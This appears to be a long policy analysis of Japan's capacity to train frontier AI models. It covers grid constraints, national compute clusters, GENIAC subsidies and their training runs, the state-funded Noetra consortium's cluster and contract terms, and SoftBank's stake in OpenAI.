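Developers of new sites around Tokyo and Osaka have reported waits of five to ten years for a large grid connection, because the utility may first have to build a substation and high-voltage lines. NTT plans a data center of up to 500 megawatts on the coast south of Osaka. Part of it would open in 2028 without waiting for the grid, running at first on fuel cells and other temporary sources, according to AiSeek's *NTT Plans Up to 1 Trillion Yen Osaka Hub* (2026). Fuel cells cost more to run than a grid connection,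 but an AI company may prefer the higher bill to years of delay.

The NTT site is meant for Anthropic, which was still negotiating the deal in October 2026. Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, is considering another 500-megawatt project in Akita, in northern Japan, which could be the country's largest data center, according to Telecompaper's *Mubadala considers JPY 1 trillion investment in new Akita AI data centre*. These projects would bring power lines and large numbers of accelerators to Japan, but foreign companies would decide how to use them.

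A site with a grid connection may matter more to Japan's latent capacity than the chips inside it. Accelerators lose most of their value within several years, while a substation lasts for decades, and Japan could fill an empty data center with new GPUs in months if suppliers were willing to sell them. If Japan held back from frontier training for some years, it could keep building grid connections for ordinary data centers, so the pause would add little delay to a later frontier effort.

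The table lists the main machines. Power figures marked "est." follow Epoch AI's method and leave out cooling.

| Machine | Owner | Chips | Power | Opened | Could the state direct its use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABCI 3.0 | AIST | 6,128 Nvidia H200 | 6 MW supply | November 2024 to January 2025 | Yes, through METI |
| ABCI-Q | AIST | 2,020 Nvidia H100 | 2.6 MW (est.) | 2025 | Yes, through METI |
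| Fugaku | RIKEN | 158,976 Fujitsu CPUs | About 30 MW | March 2021; shut since November 14, 2026 | Yes, through the science ministry |
| FugakuNEXT | RIKEN | Nvidia GPUs and Fujitsu CPUs | Design not final | Planned for about 2030 | Yes, through the science ministry |
| RIKYU | RIKEN | 1,600 Nvidia Blackwell | 3.5 MW (est.) | October 2026 | Yes, through the science ministry |
| ROQUO | RIKEN | 540 Nvidia Blackwell | 1.2 MW (est.) | June 2026 | Yes, within the terms of the NEDO project |
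| TSUBAME4.0 | Institute of Science Tokyo | 960 Nvidia H100 | 1.2 MW (est.) | April 2024 | Only with the university's cooperation |
| Miyabi | Universities of Tokyo and Tsukuba | 1,120 Nvidia GH200 | 1.4 MW (est.) | January 2025 | Only with the universities' cooperation |
| SoftBank's clusters | SoftBank | Over 11,000 Nvidia Ampere, Hopper and Blackwell | 17 MW (est.) | 2023 to 2025 | Partly, through subsidy terms; otherwise by contract |
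| Sakura Internet's cloud | Sakura Internet | About 2,000 Nvidia H100, plus later H200 and B200 | 2.5 MW (est., H100s only) | From 2024 | Partly, through subsidy terms; otherwise by contract |
| KDDI's Sakai data center | KDDI | Nvidia GB200 systems, number unclear | Unclear | January 2026 | Partly, through subsidy terms; otherwise by contract |

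## What have GENIAC's subsidies produced?

The Generative AI Accelerator Challenge (GENIAC) has helped several Japanese teams learn to train a language model from scratch on a few hundred GPUs. The largest Japanese model with published figures took about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, roughly one-fiftieth of the 10²⁶ FLOP that Grok-3 exceeded in early 2025. GENIAC's newer projects mostly build specialised models for industry, and several of them start from Chinese models.

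### How the program works

METI and its research agency NEDO started GENIAC in February 2024. They pay part of the computing bill for organisations that build AI models, support the collection of training data, and hold events where developers share knowledge. METI says the program aims to sustain Japan's ability to develop generative AI and to get businesses to use it.

GENIAC's subsidies come from the same research fund that supports Rapidus, but they are far smaller. 杉之尾, a METI official, listed ¥29 billion for AI development in the extra budget for fiscal 2023, to cover both computing and data-sharing trials. That is about 1% of what the state had given Rapidus by June 2026.

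In the first cycle, small companies and start-ups received a fixed grant for computing, while large companies received half of their costs. The grants paid only for time on Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure. By the third cycle, METI was paying small companies two-thirds of their costs. They could use any cloud provider and also claim the cost of preparing data, according to 秋元's *生成AIの開発力強化に向けて* (2025).

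The rates have stayed the same since. In its plans for 2026, METI capped the total for each call but not individual awards. Projects normally last six months, but a team can have up to a year if it trains a model from scratch, tests it with a user company and gets approval from a committee of outside experts. Recipients have to share what they learned, for example in blog posts or talks, but can keep their models, code and data private.

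For the fourth cycle, METI lets recipients either train a model from scratch or continue pretraining an existing model from any country, which means training it further on a large amount of new text. Fine-tuning, which adjusts a model with a smaller set of examples, qualifies only if the original model is Japanese. METI also bars recipients from buying computing time from public research institutes and universities, so they can't spend the subsidy on ABCI.

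The table's dates come from METI's *Selection of 16 New Projects to support the development of AI Models* (2026), and its project list comes from METI's *ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業（AI 基盤モデル及び先端半導体関連技術開発事業）中間評価報告書* (2026), an interim evaluation of the whole research fund.

| Cycle | Development period | Projects | Status in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | February to August 2024 | 10 | 5 met their targets, 5 missed |
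| 2 | October 2024 to April 2025 | 19 | 17 met their targets, 2 missed |
| 3 | August 2025 to March 2026 | 24 | All listed as on schedule |
| 4 | Late July 2026 to late January 2027 | 16 | Selected in June |

In the first two cycles, 22 of 29 projects (76%) met their targets, slightly below the 80% that METI wants from the fund as a whole. The five that missed in the first cycle were the National Institute of Informatics (NII), Sakana AI, Fujitsu, the language-model company ELYZA and the self-driving company Turing. METI blames outside events for missed targets across the fund and says the recipients have continued the work.

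A missed target is weak evidence of a bad project, because each project has its own target and METI keeps the detailed assessments confidential. NII had planned to train its model on 2.1 trillion tokens, but the version it released in September 2024 had been trained on only a third of them. The finished model, the largest of that cycle, came out that December, so NII had probably run out of time by September.

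Each cycle also takes months to start. NEDO opened applications for the third cycle on March 14, 2025 (*「ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／競争力ある生成 AI基盤モデルの開発（GENIAC）」に係る公募要領*, 2025), and development began in August. To begin frontier training quickly, Japan would need a faster way to pay for it.

### How large is a GENIAC training run?

METI's guidance to applicants gives a rough idea of the computing power involved. The worked example for the February 2024 call has a team using 30 GPU nodes, or servers, for the whole project, according to METI. The second cycle's examples use 30 and 40, according to METI (2024). With eight H100s in each, 30 nodes have 240. At 40% utilisation for 180 days, they deliver:

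240 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 15,552,000 ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Few teams would get that much useful work out of them. Recipients that used METI's arrangement with cloud companies paid for their nodes whether or not they used them, so every day of debugging used up computing time they had paid for.

The size of the finished model gives a second estimate. Training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to change the parameters:

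training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

In the first cycle, Preferred Networks' subsidiary Preferred Elements trained PLaMo-100B, a model with 100 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens. That implies an estimated 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute. The two estimates are close, so one of the larger awards was probably about 30 nodes.

### Which models did Japanese teams train from scratch?

The table applies this formula to the main Japanese models, whether or not GENIAC supported them. Preferred Elements, Stockmark, NII and Rakuten received GENIAC awards. Swallow comes from the Institute of Science Tokyo and AIST.

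| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-jp-3 172B (2024) | NII and partners | 172 billion | 2.1 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | From scratch |
| PLaMo-100B (2024) | Preferred Elements | 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | From scratch |
| Stockmark-2-100B (2025) | Stockmark | 100 billion | About 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | From scratch |
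| Sarashina2-70B (2024) | SB Intuitions | 70 billion | About 2 trillion | 9 × 10²³ | From scratch |
| tsuzumi 2 (2025) | NTT | 30 billion | Unclear | 1.8 × 10²⁴ if 10 trillion tokens | From scratch, according to NTT |
| Llama 3.3 Swallow 70B (2025) | Institute of Science Tokyo and AIST | 70 billion | About 0.3 trillion added | 1.3 × 10²³ added | Meta's Llama 3.3 |
| Rakuten AI 3.0 (2026) | Rakuten | About 700 billion | Unclear | Unclear | Almost certainly DeepSeek V3 |

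The evidence of training from scratch is strongest for NII's model, because the LLM-jp group published its training text, code and intermediate versions, which let other researchers follow the model's progress. Preferred Elements described PLaMo-100B's design and training in a technical report, and Stockmark published the mix of languages in its training data. Stockmark and SB Intuitions also released their models' parameters, so outsiders can compare them with foreign models. NTT keeps tsuzumi 2's parameters private, so its customers have to rely on NTT's own account of how the model was trained.

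SB Intuitions has also released a larger Sarashina model, with over 400 billion parameters. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many groups of parameters and uses only some of them for each token. SB Intuitions made it by copying parts of the 70-billion-parameter model and training the result further. This costs less than training a new model from scratch, and because SB Intuitions also trained the original, the larger model does not depend on a foreign developer.

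Swallow's developers openly build on Meta's work. Meta trained the original model on about 15 trillion tokens, which took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the same formula. The Japanese team added about 2% to that computation, using 256 H100s for a little over two weeks, and the resulting model is much better at Japanese than Meta's. The group has since adapted Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss in a similar way.

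Rakuten was less open about where its model came from. It joined GENIAC's third cycle to build an open-weight Japanese model (one whose parameters anyone can download) with a better memory for long interactions, according to RCR Wireless' *Rakuten gets involved in Japanese gen AI initiative*. When Rakuten released the model in March 2026, users saw that its configuration file named the architecture of DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open-weight model of almost the same size. The match in design and size makes it far more likely that Rakuten further trained DeepSeek's parameters than that it copied the architecture and trained its own parameters from scratch.

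Building on a foreign model is sensible if the aim is a good product. It also gives engineers practice in running a cluster and choosing Japanese training text, but not in choosing the architecture, designing the full mix of data or keeping a new model's training stable through trillions of tokens, all of which a frontier developer has to do. Meta and DeepSeek could also stop publishing new models, though Japanese companies would keep the parameters they have already downloaded.

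### How good are the Japanese models?

The best Japanese models compare well with older American ones in Japanese. According to 秋元's slides, a 100-billion-parameter model trained from scratch beat OpenAI's GPT-4o in Japanese. According to METI's evaluation, models with 32 billion and 7 billion parameters beat GPT-4 and cost less than ¥100 million.

Preferred Elements based its comparison for PLaMo-100B on Jaster, a collection of short Japanese question-and-answer tests. Jaster is a poor measure of general ability. It combines existing datasets whose training questions are public, so developers can prepare their models for the same kinds of question. A model can also score well by giving short answers in the right format.

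Swallow's developers tested their 70-billion-parameter model on a wider set of Japanese tasks, including question answering, translation, summarization, mathematics and code. It averaged about 0.63 out of 1, level with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and just behind GPT-4o at 0.65. In December 2025 Rakuten reported that its new model scored about 8.9 out of 10 on Japanese MT-Bench, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o. MT-Bench covers writing, reasoning and several other skills, but it has only 80 questions and another AI model grades the answers, so a difference of 0.2 between two such high scores means little.

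GPT-4o is also easy to beat, since OpenAI released it in May 2024. No Japanese model is among the current leaders on Artificial Analysis' general leaderboard, and Japanese developers rarely publish comparisons with frontier models, which suggests that their models would lose. If a company's best general model in early 2026 was slightly better than GPT-4o, it was probably well over a year behind the frontier in reasoning, and possibly two years.

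Japanese models still have an advantage in some narrower uses. A company may want a model that knows Japanese law and business customs, or one small enough to run on its own server. NTT, for example, designed tsuzumi 2 to run on a single GPU. Such a model can succeed commercially without bringing Japan much closer to training frontier models.

### Who in Japan can train a large model?

Very few Japanese teams have trained a single model on thousands of chips. The Fugaku-LLM group did so using Fugaku's CPUs. Among GPU users, SB Intuitions is the most likely to have done it, because SoftBank owns a cluster of 4,000 Blackwell GPUs. The GENIAC teams have mostly worked with hundreds of GPUs.

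Going from hundreds of GPUs to many thousands changes the work because failures become much more frequent. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on about 16,000 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one every three hours. If failures rise in proportion to the number of GPUs, a team with 240 would have one about every nine days and could restart the job by hand. A team with 100,000 would have one every half hour and would need software that restarts the job within minutes.

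Japanese teams have written about some of the other problems that arise in training. LLM-jp's engineers found that a large model was learning too slowly because of one setting in the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters. They had copied the value from Meta's description of Llama 2, and a much smaller one worked better. Preferred Elements added two techniques to PLaMo-100B that stop some internal values from growing until training collapses. Although a new team can't learn to run 100,000 GPUs by reading, it can learn both of these lessons that way, which is a good reason for METI to insist that recipients publish their know-how.

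Japan has few people experienced in training large models. NII, Preferred Networks, Stockmark and SB Intuitions have each trained a model of at least 70 billion parameters from scratch. If 10 to 20 engineers at each did the central work, Japan has 40 to 80 people with that experience. Some work on several projects. Rio Yokota of the Institute of Science Tokyo, for instance, has contributed to Fugaku-LLM, Swallow and LLM-jp. More than a thousand people have joined the LLM-jp group, but most have never led a large training run.

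Sakana AI has some of the best-known researchers in Tokyo. Its co-founder Llion Jones co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design used in most language models, and another co-founder, David Ha, led a Google research team there. But most of its best-known work, like Fugu Ultra, combines existing models.

Foreign AI laboratories also employ people in Tokyo. Google DeepMind has researchers there, and OpenAI and Anthropic opened offices in 2024 and 2025, though these mainly serve customers. A Japanese project could try to hire from these companies, and could probably also try to hire Japanese researchers who work for them in California or London. These hires would bring the experience that Japan most lacks, but they would be expensive and could not legally bring their employers' code or trade secrets.

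### Does GENIAC support too many small projects?

GENIAC has supported 69 projects in four cycles, which is a lot for a program of its size. For a small separate program in fiscal 2024, METI's *生成AIに係る情報処理基盤産業振興事業* proposed narrowing support in stages to only those developers with globally competitive models. GENIAC instead grew from 10 projects per cycle to 24 before dropping back to 16.

In 2026, one of METI's outside reviewers of the research fund found it hard to tell what so many separate projects had achieved. Another said that good totals did not show whether Japan had got the results it wanted from a national program. Both were commenting on the whole fund, including chips and telecoms, but their complaints apply to GENIAC too.

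Suppose METI had spent the entire ¥29 billion on one model. At ¥1,000 for an hour on an H100, a plausible price for 2024, the money would have bought 29 million GPU-hours. At 40% utilisation, that gives:

29,000,000 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 4.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is about 19 times the computation used for NII's model and twice Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, but less than half of that used for Grok-3. A six-month run of that size needs about 6,700 H100s, slightly more GPUs than ABCI has now. Japan might have found them on a foreign cloud, but no Japanese team had ever run a comparable job. METI would also have had to choose a team before it knew which ones were capable, and half of the first ten missed their targets.

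Spreading the money was therefore the better choice in 2024. METI described the first cycle as a way to build developers' basic strength, and some teams have continued to build on it. ABEJA, a Tokyo AI company, and the Preferred Networks group have won awards in all four cycles. Turing missed its target in the first cycle and met it in the second.

The case for many small awards has become weaker as a way of preparing for frontier training. In NEDO's summaries of the fourth cycle, most projects serve a particular industry:

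- The security company Asilla is adapting Qwen3.5 to recognise unusual events in camera footage, with models of 4 and 27 billion parameters.
- The online marketplace Mercari is also using Qwen3.5, to help customers find second-hand goods from vague descriptions.
- Spectee is training PLaMo on its disaster reports so that local governments can respond faster.
- Direava is building an 8-billion-parameter model that warns surgeons of possible complications.

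These are reasonable uses of public money if they work. Japanese companies own data that foreign developers can't easily get, and Japan is short of workers in many of the industries involved. But adapting a 27-billion-parameter model for cameras teaches an engineer only a little of what training a frontier model requires.

Two of the fourth-cycle projects are closer to it. Epigenetic AI plans to train a 66-billion-parameter model from scratch on 1.32 trillion tokens of data about chemical marks on human DNA. By the standard formula, one pass through the data would take about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. The real figure may be much lower because the company plans to compress its very long sequences. The engineers would get practice in large-scale training even though the model does not use language.

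Sakana AI plans to continue training a model with about a trillion parameters, which it says would be a first for Japan. Training usually needs around 16 bytes of memory per parameter, to hold the parameters, the proposed changes and the optimizer's records. A trillion parameters would take 16 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of 114 H200s before the model processed any text. Sakana's engineers will have to split the model across many servers and keep them all busy, as frontier developers do. They also plan to use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, to make the model better at research and using software tools. But they won't have to train the original model, and the project is due to finish within about six months.

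METI is widening GENIAC further, and reports that new programs in 2026 support nine projects on industrial data and two on models for robots. A student contest offers computing worth up to ¥400 million to people aged 12 to 29, according to NEDO's *GENIAC-PRIZE* (2026). The contest is a cheap way to find talented people early. Companies that build datasets with GENIAC money must offer them to a much larger national model project. In *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative as SoftBank consortium targets physical AI*, Chen (2026) reports up to ¥1 trillion of support for that project over five years.

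METI could do more for Japan's latent capacity by reserving part of each cycle for one run that trains a model from scratch on several thousand GPUs. The winner would have to publish its failures as well as its successes. At ¥1,000 per GPU-hour, 4,000 H100s for 100 days would cost ¥9.6 billion, about a third of the fiscal 2023 AI budget, and would provide about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The resulting model would not be at the frontier, but the team would have dealt with failures every half day or so, and Japan would have more people ready to run a larger cluster.

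## Is Noetra a frontier project?

Noetra is not trying to reach the frontier. Its first goal is a model about as good as the open-weight models that Japanese companies already use, and its later goals are models for robots and factories. But by mid-2028 it could have Japan's largest AI cluster and many of the country's most experienced model builders, and both would help if Japan later decided to train frontier models.

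### A contract that Noetra has to keep earning

METI announced on June 30, 2026 that it had chosen Noetra, with the research institute AIST as its partner. State support could reach ¥1 trillion over five years, according to News On Japan's *METI to Provide 1 Trillion Yen to SoftBank Alliance and Others*. METI budgeted ¥387.3 billion ($2.4 billion) for fiscal 2026. That is more than half the size of Japan's AI infrastructure market in 2025, according to IDC's *Japan's National AI Infrastructure* (2026).

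GENIAC pays part of a developer's computing bill, but the state is paying for all of Noetra's contracted work. NEDO's *「AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」基本計画*, the project's basic plan, gives two main reasons for this. The GPUs cost more up front than a private Japanese company could easily pay. The market for a Japanese general model could also depend on how far foreign governments extend their trade controls, which investors can't predict. The state is therefore funding Noetra partly in case Japan loses access to foreign models.

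The later money is not guaranteed. NEDO's call for proposals, *「AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」の公募要領* (2026), sets Noetra's first contract to run only to March 2028. Outside experts review the project every year, and NEDO can then change the work, raise or cut the budget, or stop the project. METI also plans regular check-ins between these reviews. Noetra's main cluster is due to open three months after the first contract ends, so the company will have to win a renewal before it can train anything there.

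### Forty-four owners and about 100 engineers

Sony, SoftBank, NEC and Honda are Noetra's core members. The other 40 investors include the robot makers Fanuc and Yaskawa, several steelmakers and banks, and the AI developers Preferred Networks, Rakuten and Sakana AI. Honda's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model*, the companies' joint announcement of July 2026, names 42 of the 44 investors. Neither Toyota nor NTT, which trained its own model from scratch, is among the 42.

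Hironobu Tamba, the chief executive, came from SoftBank, where he led development of the Sarashina models. Daisuke Okanohara, the head of Preferred Networks, leads the joint research and development. Most of the engineers are on loan from the core members, other investors, AIST and Preferred Networks.

Noetra planned to have about 100 engineers and researchers in fiscal 2026, according to GENIAC (2026). It intended to recruit and train them before dividing them among teams working on language, multimodal models, models of the physical world and longer-term research. Perhaps 40 to 80 people in Japan have done the central work of training a large model from scratch, and some of them work elsewhere, so much of Noetra's team will be learning on the job. This helps Japan's latent capacity because, even if Noetra fails, its engineers will return to their employers with experience that few people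 in Japan have now.

AIST runs a separate research program alongside Noetra's development work. It covers five areas, including robotics and AI agents, and professors at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States lead two of them. *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」，斥資兆圓打造國家級AI平台，確立技術主權！* (台灣產經新聞網, 2026) reports that 13 research institutions will take part, including Oxford and Cambridge. NEDO wanted foreign partners because it doubted that Japanese companies could keep up alone.

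### From a language model to a model of the physical world

Noetra plans to start with a reasoning model that is good at Japanese and can follow instructions and work through problems. It then plans to build an "omni-modal" model, which handles text, images, video and audio together. The last stage is a model that represents space and physical properties, which a robot could use to predict, for example, what will happen when it grips a part.

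| Date | Noetra's plan | The state's terms |
|---|---|---|
| By March 2027 | First version of the reasoning model | At least one model with its parameters released to Japanese developers, then one every fiscal year |
| April 2027 | Construction of the cluster begins | |
| March 2028 | | First contract ends |
| June 2028 | The cluster begins operating | |
| By March 2029 | Model for text, images, video and audio | The model must also generate training data for other companies' models |
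| By March 2031 | Model of the physical world | Final target; the project ends |

When METI reported on the project in August 2026, Noetra was still setting up its teams and had not released a model. Its reasoning model, due by March 2027, will be the first real evidence of its ability.

METI set a modest standard for that model. The ministry's plan for judging the project, *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業 効果検証シナリオ（初版）* (2026), calls for basic performance on a par with the open models that Japanese companies commonly use. METI left the exact tests and scores to expert committees, which will revise them each year. Even a model that matched Kimi K3.1 Pro, from a Chinese developer known for open-weight models, would be well behind the leaders on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard.

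Noetra doesn't need its own cluster to meet this first goal, and it plans to start on machines run by Japanese providers. DeepSeek trained V3, a strong open-weight model for its time, with about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. SoftBank's cluster of 4,000 Blackwell GPUs could do that much computation in about 11 days at 40% utilisation. Noetra would need much more time for experiments and failed runs, and newer open models have taken more computation. Even so, its engineers will probably limit it more than its chips will until 2028.

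### The cluster

The planned cluster has about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin GPUs and half as many Nvidia CPUs. Noetra will install them in racks of 72 GPUs, linked by Nvidia Ethernet equipment, according to Verdict. That comes to about 382 racks. IDC puts the cluster's peak 8-bit speed at at least 30 times that of ABCI 3.0.

Published reports give the site a capacity of 140 megawatts. Its actual draw should be lower. Trade reports put a Rubin GPU's maximum power at 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts, depending on how the operator sets it. By Epoch AI's method, the computers would need:

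27,500 × 1.8 kW × 1.82 ≈ 90 megawatts

27,500 × 2.3 kW × 1.82 ≈ 115 megawatts

With cooling, the whole site would draw between 97 and 124 megawatts. Epoch AI worked out its multiplier of 1.82 for older servers, so these figures are rough, but 140 megawatts appears to leave some room for storage and extra equipment.

The joint announcement did not name a site. Japanese press reports point to Sakai, where SoftBank planned its data center in Sharp's former display factory. *SoftBank leads Japan's sovereign AI push, with Foxconn eyeing the compute backbone* (Tu, 2026) names the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn as a likely infrastructure partner. Foxconn is Sharp's largest shareholder, and Sharp has invested in Noetra, so the reports are consistent with each other. An existing building with a large power supply would explain how Noetra expects to finish construction in 14 months.

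### How Noetra compares with a leading laboratory

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024. Noetra's maximum of ¥1 trillion, or roughly $6 billion, must cover both staff and machines for five years. The budget is also concentrated at the start, so if the total reaches ¥1 trillion, about ¥613 billion will remain after fiscal 2026, or ¥153 billion ($950 million) a year. By 2030 that would probably buy a small fraction of a frontier laboratory's computing.

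The gap in electrical power is similar. OpenAI's first Stargate site, in Abilene, Texas, was designed for about 1.2 gigawatts, more than eight times the capacity of Noetra's site, and was scheduled for completion in 2026, two years before Noetra's. Noetra's Rubin chips will also be aging when the site opens, because Nvidia planned to ship Rubin from late 2026 and a newer generation, Feynman, in 2028.

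Noetra's team of 100 is a smaller disadvantage. OpenAI employs thousands of people, but many of them sell or maintain its products. DeepSeek credited about 200 people with V3 and trained it on only 2,048 GPUs. A good team of Noetra's size could build a respectable general model, but it would struggle to run several large research programs at once, and Noetra plans to work on language, video, audio and robotics.

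Yutaka Matsuo, who chairs the government's expert committee on AI strategy, said at Noetra's launch event that Japan still struggled to compete with the most advanced models, according to GENIAC (2026). The government chose to focus on factories because American and Chinese companies were becoming too hard to catch in the most advanced general models, according to 快科技's *黄仁勋亲临站台 软银索尼本田等44家日企联手搞AI* (2026), which cites Nikkei.

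### Is this Japan's last chance?

Tamba told Reuters in July that Noetra was a last chance for Japan to matter in the next wave of AI. The Next Web's *Noetra’s CEO calls his robot AI startup a ‘last chance’ for Japan* (2026) sets out the argument that Japan missed the race to build language models, but that the race to build models for robots is still open and Japan has the factories and robot makers to compete. Tamba wants to offer an alternative to American and Chinese systems.

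The argument depends mainly on data. Language models learn from text that anyone can collect from the internet, but few people publish records of how a worn cutting tool sounds or how much force it takes to seat a connector. Japanese manufacturers have this information and treat it as a trade secret. Tamba has warned that companies using foreign language models risk accidentally sending confidential information abroad, according to Asia Times. Manufacturers might trust a model under Japanese control with data they would never give to OpenAI or Alibaba.

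This is a good commercial argument, though its supporters may exaggerate Japan's lead. The Next Web puts Japan's share of the world market for industrial robots at close to 70%, while the International Federation of Robotics has put its share of production nearer 40%. Companies would also have to share their data with Noetra. IDC analyst Shinya Kato thinks Noetra has the technical skill it needs but doubts that 44 companies, some of them direct competitors, will hand over their most valuable records. Noetra would first have to settle where to store the data and who could see it.

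Kato also worries that if each investor pushes for a model that suits its own products in return for its support, the result could be "optimal for no one". This is a real danger because the investors own Noetra, hold the data it needs and have lent it many of its engineers. The state's reviews could help, since Noetra can turn down an investor's request by pointing to a target it has to meet. But METI has its own long list of aims for the project, from factory productivity to lower carbon emissions.

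Tamba's deadline may also be too late for his own plan. The cluster opens in 2028 and the model of the physical world is due by March 2031, while American and Chinese companies, including Nvidia, are already building robot models. According to IDC, Fanuc, Yaskawa and Kawasaki Heavy Industries, all Noetra investors, committed to building on Nvidia's open robot models in the week of Noetra's launch. They can switch to Noetra's model later, but it will have to be better than what they have by then.

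Noetra therefore depends on Nvidia for its chips and networking while competing with Nvidia's models. In his speech at the launch, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Japan should not outsource its "national intellectual capital" and announced that Nvidia would supply the platform. Japan owns the model but relies on Nvidia for the hardware to build its successor. If Nvidia stopped selling to Japan after 2028, Noetra could keep training on the GPUs it had, but it could not expand.

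### What the state gets in return

The government has much stronger rights over Noetra than over Rapidus, TSMC or SoftBank's clusters. NEDO owns any equipment costing ¥500,000 or more that a company buys under the contract. That should include the 27,500 GPUs, although SoftBank or another company may own the building that houses them. NEDO and Noetra will decide during the project what happens to the equipment after it ends.

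NEDO will also own the model. Japanese companies can usually keep the patents and software they develop with state research money, but NEDO set that rule aside for Noetra's part of the project. NEDO's special contract terms, *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業に関する特別約款（開発枠用）* (2026), require Noetra to transfer its patents, programs, databases and designated know-how to NEDO free of charge, then apply for a licence to use them.

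Noetra can ask for a priority licence, normally for up to five years, during which NEDO would not license the same technology to anyone new. A long priority licence on an important part of the model would conflict with the project's purpose of giving Japanese companies a shared model to build on. METI wants at least 80% of the state-supported companies working on AI for robots and factories to be using the model by fiscal 2030. NEDO can refuse a priority licence if it gives reasons, and it probably should for anything that other developers need.

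Foreigners may not get the same access to Noetra's models. Noetra will release the models' parameters within Japan under managed disclosure, according to NEDO's summary of the winning proposal, *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業*. Japan's foreign exchange and trade law requires METI's permission to send controlled technology abroad. It also covers technical advice and the sharing of controlled technology with people in Japan who are under strong foreign influence. NEDO required bidders to describe how they would prevent leaks, and it can cancel the contract over a violation of the law.

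These controls could make the model less popular. A developer can download Alibaba's Qwen in minutes without identifying themselves. To keep Noetra's parameters in Japan, someone will have to check each user and trust them not to pass on a copy. If the checks are slow, many Japanese companies will probably keep using the Chinese model.

NEDO's power to change the project when government policy changes is the most useful right for latent capacity. If Japan decided to start frontier training after mid-2028, METI and NEDO could give Noetra a new goal at the next review and use GPUs that the state already owned. Redirecting the engineers would be harder, since most of them still work for the companies that lent them.

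## Does SoftBank's capital give Japan access to frontier AI?

SoftBank owns about 13% of OpenAI, and its subsidiary SB Energy plans to own one of the world's largest AI data centers, in Ohio. Neither the stake nor the data center gives Japan a right to OpenAI's models or the data center's computers. SoftBank could help Japan most with money, since its OpenAI shares are worth many times the Japanese government's maximum support for Noetra. But SoftBank borrowed heavily to buy the shares, and if it sold them, it would have no obligation to spend the proceeds in Japan.

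Two listed companies share the SoftBank name. The parent, SoftBank Group, invests around the world and holds the OpenAI shares. Its mobile phone subsidiary, SoftBank Corp., runs the GPU clusters in Japan.

### How SoftBank built its stake

SoftBank Group began investing in OpenAI in September 2024. In March 2025 it agreed to a much larger investment of up to $40 billion and planned to pass $10 billion of that to other investors, according to SoftBank Group's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025). It paid $7.5 billion of its own share in April and the last $22.5 billion on December 26. That brought its stake to about 11%, according to SoftBank Group's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025).

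In February 2026 SoftBank agreed to invest another $30 billion in OpenAI, at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) set out three payments of $10 billion each. SoftBank made them on April 1, July 1 and October 1, raising its total investment to $64.6 billion and its stake to about 13%, as 每经网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026) reported.

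The second $30 billion added only two percentage points because OpenAI was selling new shares to other investors at the same time. The whole round valued the company at $852 billion, according to The Next Web's *SoftBank cuts OpenAI-backed margin loan target by 40% to $6bn* (2026). The new shares diluted SoftBank's existing 11%, and its own purchase more than made up the difference:

11% × 730/852 + 30/852 ≈ 9.4% + 3.5% ≈ 13%

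SoftBank also took part in an $11 billion round in November that valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026), so SoftBank's total may now be slightly higher.

SoftBank holds its OpenAI shares through an investment fund, Vision Fund 2. Masayoshi Son, SoftBank's founder and chief executive, personally owns 17% of that fund, according to *Softbank Posts 4th Straight Quarterly Profits on OpenAI Gains*. Part of any profit may therefore go to Son rather than the company.

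### What rights come with the shares?

SoftBank owns 13% of OpenAI, a stake that might earn an investor a board seat at an ordinary company, but OpenAI's *Our structure* lists no director from SoftBank. A nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation appoints every director and can replace them at any time. SoftBank also has no right to send an observer to board meetings, according to Particle.news' *SoftBank’s $60 Billion OpenAI Stake Raises Internal Alarm* (2026), a summary of press reports. Some people close to SoftBank resent this. They think OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, treats Son as an inferior partner, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Gizmodo's *SoftBank Insiders Are Reportedly Worried Their CEO Keeps Falling for Wallet Inspectors*.

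Buying more shares would not give SoftBank control of OpenAI, because the OpenAI Foundation's control comes from a special class of stock. The Foundation could sell its whole 26% stake and still choose the board (Aguilar and Bracy, 2026, *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*).

OpenAI's safety rules make it even harder for a shareholder to obtain a model. Under an agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI's directors may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security issues. The Foundation can also halt the release of a model, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). Sending a copy of a frontier model to Japan would almost certainly count as a security issue, so the directors could not legally agree to it just to please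 a large investor.

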